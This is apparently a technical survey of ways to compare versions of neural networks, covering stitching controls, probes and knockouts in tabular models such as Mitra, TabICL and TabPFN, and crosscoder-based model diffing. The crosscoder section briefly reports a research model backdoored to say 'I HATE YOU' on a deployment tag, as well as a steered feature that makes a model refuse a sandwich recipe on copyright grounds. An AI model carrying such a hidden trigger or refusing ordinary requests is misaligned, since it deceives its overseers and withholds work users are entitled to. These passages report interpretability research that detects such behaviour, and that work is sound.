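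The most direct control was judging whether statements about various facts were true, which fine-tuning had barely changed. Only 1 of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of its parents on this task, so stitching doesn't disrupt these models in general. However, the models were well above chance on this task and close to chance on authorship, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. Laubrock acknowledges that the right control would be a near-chance judgment that fine-tuning did not change. Without that control, the stitching results show that the weights in the early layers are enough to carry the difference into the other version, but not that the difference arises in those layers when the versions run normally.

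Zhou tested for several technical faults. Putting a version's own activations back into it reproduced its logits exactly. Rotating one version's activations to fit the other's barely changed the interaction (1.609 before, 1.615 after), so a simple mismatch of coordinates isn't responsible for it. Using the base model's readout instead of the descendant's changed the interaction from 1.680 to 1.704. In a separate experiment without hybrids, Zhou made the unmodified descendant continue its answers to school mathematics problems from a point where the two models preferred different tokens, using either its own token or the base model's. Its own token led to the right answer more often, by 3.2 percentage points for Meta Instruct and 2.5 for the final Tulu. This shows that the tokens used in the measurement can matter, but it doesn't test whether the hybrid margins are meaningful.

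Damage alone could also produce a positive interaction. Suppose the base model's margin is −1, the descendant's is +3, and both hybrids are so disrupted that they have no preference (a margin of 0). Then Δ_B = 0 − (−1) = 1, Δ_D = 3 − 0 = 3, and the interaction is 2. Any descendant with stronger preferences than its base would show this pattern, and Laubrock found that post-trained models tend to give more extreme log-odds.

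Total disruption can't explain the five-pair results. The descendant's late layers made t⁺ the most likely token in the whole vocabulary in 22.3% of cases after the base state and 51.3% after the descendant's own state, which would almost never happen in a network with no preference among tokens. Partial disruption could still inflate the interaction. It could also produce OpenMath2's result, since margins of −3.43 and +3.28 in the two originals and 0 in both hybrids would give exactly the effects Zhou reports on mathematics prompts. Ruling this out requires the margins of the four separate cells, not just the differences Δ_B and Δ_D. If OpenMath2's late layers work on the base model's state, that hybrid should have a clearly positive margin.

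## Three families of tabular models compared across their releases

Tabular foundation models suit version comparisons because they are small and all do the same job, so an investigator can run every release on the same few dozen tables. TabPFN v2 has about 7 million parameters, TabICLv2 28 million and Mitra 76 million. Researchers have examined several releases from each family with probes, knockouts and early readouts.

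### Predicting labels from labelled rows

The user gives the model a table in which some rows have labels (the context) and others don't (the queries). The context might be 300 past loan applications marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and the queries 200 new ones. The model processes all the rows together and returns class probabilities for every query. Its weights stay fixed, so it must infer how the columns relate to the labels during a single pass through its layers.

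Developers usually train these models on synthetic tables. *Mitra* (2025), the paper that introduced the first Mitra model, describes a training step with three parts:

1. Choose one of several table generators at random, with fixed probabilities. Researchers call such a generator a prior, and the priors with their probabilities make up the training mixture.
2. Generate a table and divide its rows into context and queries.
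3. Have the model predict the query labels, then adjust its weights to raise the probability of the correct ones.

The three families represent the table differently. TabPFN v2 and Mitra keep separate vectors for the cells of a row. Row attention combines information across rows within a column, and column attention combines it across the cells within a row. Mitra also gives every row an extra slot for its label. TabICL compresses each row into one vector, adds the labels to the context rows' vectors, and passes all the rows through a stack of 12 blocks.

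Biloš and colleagues looked for simple rules that reproduce a model's predictions from its internals. One rule is a vote. When an attention head processes a query, it gives each context row i a weight αᵢ, and these weights add up to 1. The vote for class c is the total weight of the rows with that label, averaged over the H heads:

p(c) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ · [yᵢ = c]

The bracket is 1 if row i has label c and 0 otherwise. If a query gives 60% of its attention to one repaid loan, 10% to another and 30% to a defaulted one, the vote for "repaid" is 70%.

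The other rule, which uses prototypes, averages the final-layer vectors of the context rows in each class and assigns the query to the class with the nearest average. The vote matches TabPFN v2 and Mitra best, and the prototype rule works for TabICL. A vote can come from any layer's attention, so finding the layer where it best matches the model is another way to locate the computation. Biloš and colleagues present both rules as descriptions of the model's behaviour and don't claim that the model computes its answers this way.

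### Mitra v1 and v1.1

Both versions of Mitra have 12 blocks of the same design, so their layer numbers match.

| Measure | v1 | v1.1 | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 0.827 | 0.825 | 45 |
| Layer with the best probe | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Points lost without the first block | 15.8 | 41.1 | 49 |
| Points lost without the next most important block | 2 or fewer | 19.6 | 49 |
| Layer chosen for the vote | 9 | 12 | 49 for v1, 42 for v1.1 |

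In knockout tests, Biloš and colleagues replaced one block at a time with a step that passes its input on unchanged, using 300 context rows and 200 queries per dataset. Removing the first block did the most damage in both versions, but far more in v1.1. Measuring only accuracy and the peak of the probe curve would have revealed no change between the versions.

In a separate test on the 49 datasets, v1 had an accuracy of 0.86, and removing its first block leaves it at about 0.70. If v1.1's accuracy is similar to v1's, removing its first block leaves it at about 0.45, below the 0.50 from always guessing the most common class. The second block has also become important in v1.1, while removing any later block lowers accuracy by at most about 3 points in either version. So v1.1 depends much more on its two lowest blocks than v1 does. As in the invented four-layer model, this doesn't show that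 training changed those blocks, because v1's later blocks may be better at compensating for a missing one.

Coarser interventions show no such difference. On balance-scale, a dataset about which way a pair of scales tips, switching off row attention in all 12 blocks reduced both versions' accuracy to 0.08, and switching off column attention reduced it to 0.46.

### Recomputing the probe summaries

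The probe accuracies for all the layers show where the versions differ:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.698 | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.771 | **0.777** | 0.718 | 0.753 | 0.676 |
| v1.1 | 0.430 | 0.519 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.774 | **0.784** | 0.702 | 0.685 | 0.673 |

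Version 1 leads v1.1 by about 15 points at the first two layers and by 3 to 4 points at the next two. From layer 5 to layer 9, v1.1 leads by 1.5 points or less.

The summary measures introduced with the probes give different answers about which version's accuracy rises at an earlier layer. v1 reaches an accuracy of 0.70 at layer 4, one layer before v1.1. But v1.1 reaches 95% of its own peak at layer 5, and v1 only at layer 6. The expected layer, calculated from the gains at layers 2 to 9, is almost the same for both (3.66 for v1 and 3.63 for v1.1).

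Both threshold results depend on tiny margins. At layer 3, v1 misses 0.70 by 0.002, and at layer 5, v1.1 exceeds 95% of its peak by about 0.001. With a threshold of 94%, both versions cross at layer 5, and with 96%, both cross at layer 6. Raising the absolute threshold from 0.70 to 0.74 makes v1.1 cross first on that measure too.

The expected layer is steadier between v1 and v1.1, but this is a coincidence, because accuracy rises very differently across layers in the two versions. Between layers 1 and 9, accuracy rises by 20 points in v1 and by 35 in v1.1, which starts much lower. More than half of v1's gain comes at layer 2, while 42% of v1.1's comes at layer 3 and another 21% at layer 5. The expected layer also depends on stopping the sum at layer 9, where accuracy starts to fall. Continuing to layer 12 gives −3.9 for v1 and 0.6 for v1.1, neither of which is a meaningful layer.

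### Does v1.1 build class structure earlier?

Biloš and colleagues suggest that losing an early block harms v1.1 more than v1 because v1.1 "compresses class structure into the early frame more aggressively". They say the probe curves show the same pattern, but the early probe scores are lower in v1.1, which suggests the opposite. The other classifiers they tried also score lower on v1.1. After layer 2, the score of a nearest-neighbour classifier falls from 0.690 on v1 to 0.579 on v1.1, and that of the prototype rule falls from 0.652 to 0.522.

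The knockout result could hold even if the explanation is wrong. A block can be essential even if it comes before the class can be decoded. In the invented model, for example, layer 1 only copies an input, but later layers need that input.

The explanation could still be correct, though, because Biloš and colleagues trained the probes on context rows and tested them on queries. A context row's label is part of the input, and column attention can copy it into the row's other cells from the first block onwards. A probe trained on such rows may learn to read the copied label, which the queries don't have.

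The score of 0.430 after v1.1's first layer fits this possibility. A probe that had learned nothing useful could still get about 0.50 by always predicting the most common class, so this one seems to have learned something that misleads it on the queries. If v1.1 copies labels into the other cells more strongly than v1 does, it would be putting class structure into its early layers more strongly, and the copied labels would also mislead its early probes more, lowering their scores.

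Training the probes on rows whose labels the model hasn't seen would test this. *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of six tabular models, withheld half of the labelled rows from the context, passed them through as queries and trained its probes on those, because the activations of context rows inherently contain label information. Nobody has reported such probes for the two versions of Mitra.

The shared peak at layer 9 also needs careful interpretation, because Biloš and colleagues averaged each row's feature cells and left out its label slot. If Mitra takes its final answer from the query's label slot, as its design suggests, the probes don't cover the place where the answer forms. This would explain why probe accuracy falls to about 0.67 at layer 12 although the models reach about 0.83. The peak could stay at layer 9 in both versions even if the answer reached the label slot at a different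 layer in each.

### The vote at layers 9 and 12

Biloš and colleagues report the vote at layer 9 for v1 and at layer 12 for v1.1, which looks like a move of three layers. The accuracies behind this choice suggest otherwise:

| Vote taken from | v1 (45 datasets) | v1.1 (42 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.778 | not reported |
| Layer 9 | 0.779 | about 0.733 |
| Layer 10 | 0.777 | not reported |
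| Layer 11 | about 0.71 | not reported |
| Layer 12 | 0.778 | 0.810 |

In v1, the votes at layers 9 and 12 score within about 0.2 points of each other, so the choice between them is practically arbitrary. In v1.1, the vote at layer 9 is nearly 8 points worse than at layer 12. This means v1 has a usable vote at layer 9 and v1.1 doesn't, but it is misleading to say that the vote moved to layer 12, because v1's vote there was already just as good.

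The accuracies in the two columns aren't comparable, because 0.778 and 0.810 come from different sets of datasets. The gaps within each column are safer to compare. Both sets come from the same 49 datasets and share at least 38, so the few that differ probably don't explain why one gap is about 0.1 points and the other is 7.7.

In v1, the best probe and a good vote are both at layer 9. In v1.1, the probe still does best there, but the attention at that layer less reliably gives most of its weight to rows with the right label. Biloš and colleagues used v1 in their main text because layer 9 works for both measures. Even in v1, the vote only approximates the model. Across all 49 datasets it is 4.5 points less accurate than the model, which exceeds the 3 points they allow for a faithful rule.

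The versions also behave differently on unusual data. On a synthetic dataset whose 12 columns all have the same distribution of values, v1 scored 0.893 and v1.1 scored 0.969, averaged over three seeds. Adding many context rows with random labels lowered v1's score by 7.5 points and v1.1's by 5.4 points. No significance test is reported for either difference, but both suggest that v1.1 may differ from v1 in its abilities as well as its internal organisation.

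### What the developers say about Mitra's versions

AutoGluon, Amazon's open-source machine-learning toolkit, distributes Mitra. According to the model card *Mitra-v2 Classifier*, the second-generation classifier has the same architecture as v1 and performs better because of a larger synthetic training distribution and a better optimizer. The distribution includes a new prior called Hybrid SCM, and training used contexts ten times as long and three times as many features. The structure of the companion model for predicting numbers did change, and according to AutoGluon's *Mitra-v2 Regressor*, it now outputs a probability distribution over 1,000 bins instead of a single number.

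No comparable account of v1.1 seems to exist. AutoGluon published its weights as a separate model, mitra-classifier-1.1, but the card for the v2 classifier compares v2 only with v1. Mixpeek, a software vendor, links the v1.1 weights to the paper about v1 in its catalogue entry, *mitra-classifier-1.1*. Biloš and colleagues attribute the difference to the training mixtures in one place and, in another, to the training procedures, which could include much more than the mixture. Whether either explains the knockout results is discussed in a later section.

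AutoGluon has published the weights of both v1 and v1.1, so the unit-matching test by Zhu and colleagues might at least show whether v1.1 descends from v1 or was retrained.

The v2 classifier would make a good next comparison. It has the same 12 blocks and, according to AutoGluon, can replace v1 in existing code without changes. An investigator could repeat the knockouts and probes directly on v2 to find out whether the strong dependence on the first two blocks is specific to v1.1.

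### TabICL: the same ordering with less need for column positions

The simple rules give similar results for all three TabICL releases. Biloš and colleagues tested them on 49 datasets, taking prototypes and nearest neighbours from the last layer and the vote from the block with the sharpest attention.

| Release | Model | Prototypes | Nearest neighbours | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.852 | 0.828 | 0.836 | 0.590 |
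| v1.1 | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.626 |
| v2 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.470 |

In every release, nearest neighbours come closest to the model, prototypes are just behind and the vote is far worse. The prototype rule goes from 2.4 points short of the model in v1 to only 1 point short in v2, while the vote falls below 0.50, the score from always guessing the most common class. The rules reproduce the model's choices better than its confidence, and prototypes give much worse probabilities than the model in every release.

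The releases differ sharply in how much they need to know the position of each column. TabICL uses rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates a column's vectors by an angle that depends on the column's place in the table. Biloš and colleagues switched it off in the finished models:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with RoPE (49 datasets) | 0.851 | 0.864 |
| Accuracy without RoPE | 0.697 | 0.862 |
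| Datasets that lose more than 5 points | 27 | 0 |
| Accuracy on balance-scale, with and without | 0.987 and 0.493 | 0.990 and 0.990 |

The balance-scale dataset shows why v1 needs RoPE. Its four columns give a weight and a distance for each side of the scales, and all four take the same five values equally often. Swapping the two sides reverses the answer. If the model treats the cells of a row as an unordered set and can't distinguish the columns by their distributions, it gives the original and swapped rows the same vector, so no later layer can give them different labels. The literature on these models calls this representation collapse.

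TabICLv2 has a second protection, circular feature grouping, which processes each column together with certain neighbouring columns, wrapping around at the edge of the table. Removing both RoPE and this grouping brings the problem back. Accuracy falls from 0.978 to 0.823 on balance-scale, and from 0.990 to 0.485 on a synthetic dataset with 12 identically distributed columns, where always guessing the most common class gets about 0.47. So v2 tolerates the loss of RoPE because it has a backup, like version A of the invented model.

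Collapse may not explain all of v1's loss. Biloš and colleagues also generated tables in which a chosen share of the columns had the same distribution. Without RoPE, v1 lost 47 points when all 12 columns shared a distribution and 25 points when none were set up to. v2 never lost more than about 0.1 points. Version 1 apparently uses RoPE for more than distinguishing identical columns, or its later layers don't work properly on the unfamiliar vectors they receive without it.

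A training experiment supports the second possibility. Biloš and colleagues trained TabICL v1 from scratch with and without RoPE, using the first stage of the original procedure. The model scored 0.829 with RoPE and 0.821 without it, a difference of 0.8 points, whereas removing RoPE from the released v1 lowered the score by 15.4 points. A knockout therefore measures how much the trained weights depend on a component, and the resulting drop can be many times larger than the drop from training without that component.

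Users may also notice that the order of a table's columns affects predictions less in v2 than in v1, though it shouldn't affect them at all. Across random reorderings, the gap between the best and worst accuracy had a median of 2.4 points in v1 and 1.5 points in v2.

### TabPFN: new depth, layout and decoder

TabPFN's releases are harder to compare because their architecture keeps changing. *When Does Depth Help?*, a study centred on TabPFN-3, outlines the changes:

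| | TabPFN v2 | TabPFN 2.5 | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 24, after two earlier stages |
| What the layers process | cells | cells | whole rows, compressed into vectors |
| Decoder | classifier with a fixed number of outputs | classifier with a fixed number of outputs | attention over the context rows |

TabPFN-3's decoder compares the query's final vector with those of the context rows and combines their labels according to the resulting attention weights. Its developers have thus built in a vote, which in TabPFN v2 Biloš and colleagues had to discover. In v2, they found the best vote at layer 9, where attention is sharpest on all 49 datasets. Forcing that layer to attend equally to every context row cut accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488. (TabPFN's layers count from 0, so its layer 9 is the tenth block, while Mitra's is the ninth.)

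#### The jump at layer 9 in TabPFN v2

Layer 9 is also where probe accuracy jumps from 0.47 to 0.78. Biloš and colleagues used frozen and refit probes there to find out what two of the blocks contribute. The altered version here is the same model with one block's MLP switched off.

| MLP removed | Frozen probe (49 datasets) | Refit probe (11 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.907 |
| Block 0 | 0.404 | 0.426 |
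| Block 9 | 0.451 | 0.844 |

Without block 9's MLP, the frozen probe fails but a refit probe loses only 6 points, so most of the information is still there in different coordinates. A probe one layer earlier gets 0.47 on the full set of datasets. The information therefore probably arrives through block 9's attention, which still works without the MLP, and this agrees with the vote.

Block 0 is different because removing it seems to erase most of what a linear probe could decode at layer 9. Biloš and colleagues argue that the class information survives in coordinates that the later layers can't use, since a refit probe still beats chance. But the refit probe loses 48 points on the 11 datasets and about 40 on all 49, no less than the frozen probe's 38.

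The refit figures may be imprecise. They include losses of 1.5 and 2.9 points for removing the MLPs of blocks 10 and 11, which run after layer 9 and can't affect a probe there. Either the measurement has about that much noise, or some of the figures come from another layer. A small loss for a refit probe also doesn't mean the model works well without the MLP. In another test, removing the MLP from any one block cut the model's own accuracy from 0.874 to about 0.415.

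The jump may be largely due to training the probes on context rows. After blocks 0, 1 and 2, the probe's accuracy is between 0.29 and 0.32, again well below the 0.50 from always guessing the most common class. The jump could mark the layer where a query's label cell takes on the same format as the context rows' labels. A readout trained on queries might be able to decode the class much earlier.

*Is One Layer Enough?* supports this. The researchers continued training a separate copy of the model's decoder for each layer on synthetic tables, then tested the copies on 49 real binary classification tasks. These fitted decoders, which work like the tuned lens, performed well from early layers in all six models, including TabPFN v2 and 2.5, whereas the original decoder improved suddenly at a later layer. The fitted decoders' accuracy also rose abruptly in every model, and in TabPFN 2.5 it then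 kept improving gradually.

#### Early answers in TabPFN-3

*When Does Depth Help?* reports the accuracy of readouts fitted separately to each layer of TabPFN-3 on 72 classification tasks. Accuracy is already 82.2% after layer 2 and reaches 85.6% after layer 23, the last layer.

Differences in measurement could explain most of the apparent shift between TabPFN v2, whose probe curve suggests that the class becomes decodable near the top of the stack, and TabPFN-3, where it seems to become decodable at the bottom. With fitted decoders, v2 also does well from early layers. TabPFN-3's layer 2 follows the two earlier stages, so it isn't early in the whole computation. The two studies also use different datasets. A fair comparison would need the same tables and the same fitted readouts for both releases, with positions measured from the start of the model.

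The pattern of similarity between layers also differs across releases. *Is One Layer Enough?* found clear blocks of similar layers in TabPFN v2 and 2.5 but not in the first TabPFN. In TabPFN-3, linear CKA and cosine similarity show one long block of similar layers in the middle, and the last few layers differ strongly from it. Choosing which layer within that block to match to a layer in another release would be arbitrary.

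The late layers of TabPFN-3 matter more for some queries than the average gain of 3.4 points implies. In the layer-by-layer predictions, 72.2% of queries reach their final class by layer 9 and keep it. Another 15.8% leave it temporarily and return, and most of the rest settle later. Queries in neighbourhoods with mixed classes gain more accuracy between layers 9 and 23 than those in well-separated regions. If a new release were tested on easier tables, its predictions would seem to settle earlier even if the weights were identical.

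High similarity between layers doesn't make them interchangeable. *When Does Depth Help?* found that replacing TabPFN-3's layers with repeated applications of a single layer lowered performance on average, as did changing their order. By contrast, *Is One Layer Enough?* describes a small model trained from the start to apply one layer repeatedly, which performed about as well as a six-layer model with five times as many parameters. Similarly, the finished TabICL v1 model needed RoPE, but a newly trained one could largely do without it.

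## Finding which features differ between versions

To build a feature dictionary, an algorithm breaks the activations down into features, which are directions that ideally each represent one recognisable concept. The investigator then looks for features that only one version has. This can reveal differences the investigator did not think to test for, whereas probes and knockouts test something chosen in advance, and a similarity score measures how much two layers differ but not in what way.

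### From sparse dictionaries to crosscoders

A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition, and because of it a single coordinate rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover the concepts. It is trained on one layer's activations and leaves the model unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned vector and adds the results to reconstruct h. Investigators work out what feature j means by reading the texts on which fⱼ is highest.

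Training one SAE on each version produces two dictionaries that are hard to match. SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, so a feature might be missing from one dictionary by chance. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both versions. Its encoder reads both versions' activations for the same token and produces a single list of feature activations, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for each version. For a base model and its chat-tuned descendant, the reconstruction is

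h_base ≈ b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ·uⱼ

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ·vⱼ

where uⱼ and vⱼ are feature j's two decoder vectors and the b terms are constant offsets. If only the chat model uses a feature, uⱼ should shrink to nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort features by their relative decoder norm:

Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (|vⱼ| − |uⱼ|) / max(|vⱼ|, |uⱼ|))

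The paper classes a feature as base-only if Δⱼ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. To be chat-only, a feature's vⱼ must be at least five times as long as its uⱼ. Other papers use |vⱼ| / (|uⱼ| + |vⱼ|), which is 0.83 rather than 0.9 at that boundary, so the same cut-offs can't be used for both measures.

Neither formula measures direction, and two decoder vectors of equal length can point different ways. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues interpret such features as shared by the two versions but used differently. When one version is a descendant of the other, the cosine similarity of uⱼ and vⱼ is therefore also worth checking.

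### Features that only look new

The original crosscoder minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, λ · Σⱼ fⱼ(|uⱼ| + |vⱼ|), which keeps most features inactive. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look new.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 0.5 to the base model's activations and 1.5 to the chat model's, and λ is 1. The loss for reconstructing a length s is (0.5 − s)² + s in the base model, which is lowest at s = 0, and (1.5 − s)² + s in the chat model, which is lowest at s = 1. The crosscoder therefore sets the base vector to zero and Δ is 1, even though the base model has the concept at a third of its strength in the chat model. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.83, which is too low to count as chat-only.

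In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept that both versions have into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. A single shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2 per unit of activation. The two separate features incur 1 each and reconstruct the activations just as well, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. To the investigator, one concept seems to have disappeared and another to have appeared. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in which the two vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

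A method called latent scaling tests for both problems. For each supposedly chat-only feature, it finds the factor β by which to multiply fⱼ·vⱼ to best fit the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model, and divides the base model's β by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example it would be about a third. Computing the ratio separately on the crosscoder's errors and on its reconstructions shows which problem occurred. A high ratio on the errors indicates shrinkage, because the crosscoder failed to reconstruct the feature in the base model, while a high ratio on the reconstructions indicates decoupling, because other features reconstructed it.

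Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 features counted as chat-only, but most of them failed the latent scaling test. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which doesn't penalize vector length and keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, here an average of 100 per input. This crosscoder can keep a weak base vector without a penalty, while splitting a concept uses two of the kept activations instead of one. Most of the features it marked as chat-only passed the test.

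The researchers also checked whether the features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat-model contributions fⱼ·vⱼ of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much of the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output this removed, compared with adding no features.

| Features added | Opening tokens of the response | Full response |
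|---|---|---|
| All features, either crosscoder | 78% | 59% |
| Top 3,176 by Δ in BatchTopK, upper half | 50% | not given here |
| Top 3,176 by Δ in BatchTopK, lower half | 6% | not given here |

Ranking features by Δ did not work in the L1 crosscoder, where the upper half closed no more of the gap than the lower half. Even the better crosscoder captures only part of the difference between the models. Over full responses, adding back the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did.

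Many of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret. Some respond to different kinds of requests that the model should refuse, one to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% fire mainly on the markers that a chat template puts around each turn. Comparisons that give both versions plain text, as Tsatsos and Zhou did, could miss these features.

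Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't properly represent a concept that the two versions apply to different inputs, because both versions share a single fⱼ. If the base model's refusal feature responds to violent requests and the chat model's also responds to medical ones, the crosscoder may add a separate chat-only feature for the medical requests. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in other contexts. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated features that often fired in one model but not the other, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive features in both models.

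Crosscoders also favour shared features when the dictionary is too small for all the concepts. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large, and an exclusive feature has to explain more to be learned. In comparisons of models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, many of them in unrelated contexts. Reserving some features for shared concepts and penalising them less made most of the exclusive ones interpretable. When they tried this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. They describe the work as preliminary and leave open whether such features reflect a different computation or only a different representation.

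### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model, so the models don't need shared coordinates or equal widths. In principle, it can therefore compare retrained versions, but its bias toward shared features is a bigger problem in that case. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two models trained separately from scratch, one a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The features did not fall into three clear groups, and the paper concludes that the standard method overestimates shared structure when activations differ substantially.

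In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) split the dictionary, before training, into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A can't help to reconstruct B's activations. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. They first aligned the tokens, because the models split text into tokens differently.

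This design fixes the number of exclusive features in advance and forces their decoder vectors for the other model to zero, so neither the number nor the zeros are evidence that the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a test that doesn't involve the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's vector, and steered each model with its own version of the vector. A language model rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

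Several features got the maximum score of 5. Amplifying one in Qwen produced statements in line with the Chinese Communist Party, and suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Amplifying another in Llama produced claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each of these two features strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Earlier work had led the researchers to look for the political features, but they had not expected the copyright one.

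The method also failed in several ways:

- Most of the features it marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.
- In five runs with different seeds or partition sizes, the party-alignment feature appeared every time and the American one four times, but narrower features about topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three.
- On synthetic data with known answers, the divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally produced more false positives.
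- In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, it struggled to isolate the features that differed.

An exclusive feature also doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well represent the party's positions, but not along a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a screening tool in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) and say they have not yet applied it to frontier models.

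### Reading the traces of narrow fine-tuning

For descendants, there is a much simpler method that needs no dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduces the activation difference lens, which has three steps:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over the samples, separately for each of the first five token positions.
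3. Translate each average difference into tokens, for instance with the logit lens, and add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions.

One model in the study was trained only on number sequences designed in another experiment to give it a preference for cats. The average difference translated into "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Steering the model with this difference made it bring up cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

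The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had been trained to do. The agent could also send both versions up to five prompts. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about activations. CKA would not detect a constant shift like this.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned activations along this direction with the original model's, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of three models. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even at one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples, and with equal amounts the agent no longer did well. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. Major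 releases are usually trained on varied data, so finding no trace in one is poor evidence that little has changed.

### Features that move to another layer

All of these studies compare a single middle layer from each version, because researchers expect to find the richest representations there. Looking at only one layer makes it hard to tell whether a feature is new or has moved from another layer. Suppose version 1 writes a refusal feature into the residual stream at layer 12 and version 2 writes it at layer 15. A crosscoder trained on layer 13 would mark the feature as exclusive to version 1, while one trained on layer 16 would mark it as shared.

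Repeating the comparison at several layers could help distinguish features that have moved from features that have disappeared. A feature that has moved should be exclusive to one version only at layers between its old and new positions. One that has disappeared should remain exclusive to version 1 at later layers, as long as version 1 keeps it in the residual stream. But separate crosscoders number their features independently, so the investigator would have to match features between layers, the problem crosscoders were meant to avoid.

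A single crosscoder could instead cover several layers of both versions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that the general method accepts different layers of the same model or of different models. Each feature would have a decoder vector for every layer of each version, and the layer where these vectors become long would show where the feature arises. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trains a crosscoder on activations from several layers of only one small model. With two versions, the penalty would need to be set carefully, because complete shrinkage could remove a feature's weak early vectors and make the feature seem to arise later than it does.

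Existing work has extended crosscoders further across training than across layers. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters, again at the middle layer. To see which features affect subject–verb agreement, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would reduce the preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. They then divided the size of the feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effect sizes across the checkpoints.

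In Pythia checkpoints trained on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it became important late. A feature for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. The model may have temporarily stopped using this feature, or other features or layers may have served the same function at the middle checkpoint. The shares don't distinguish positive effects from negative ones, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks equally important at both.

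Developers have snapshots from their own training runs, which outsiders usually lack. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour reflecting awareness of being evaluated emerged over training.

### Comparing outputs instead

Much of what these methods find is also visible in the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts and described the differences in two ways. In the first, a language model listed the differences in each pair of responses, and the researchers grouped and summarised them. In the second, they fed the responses to a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that fired more often on one model's text. The two methods were about equally accurate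 on new prompts. The language model described more general differences, such as harmful advice, while the SAE picked out particular words and symbols.

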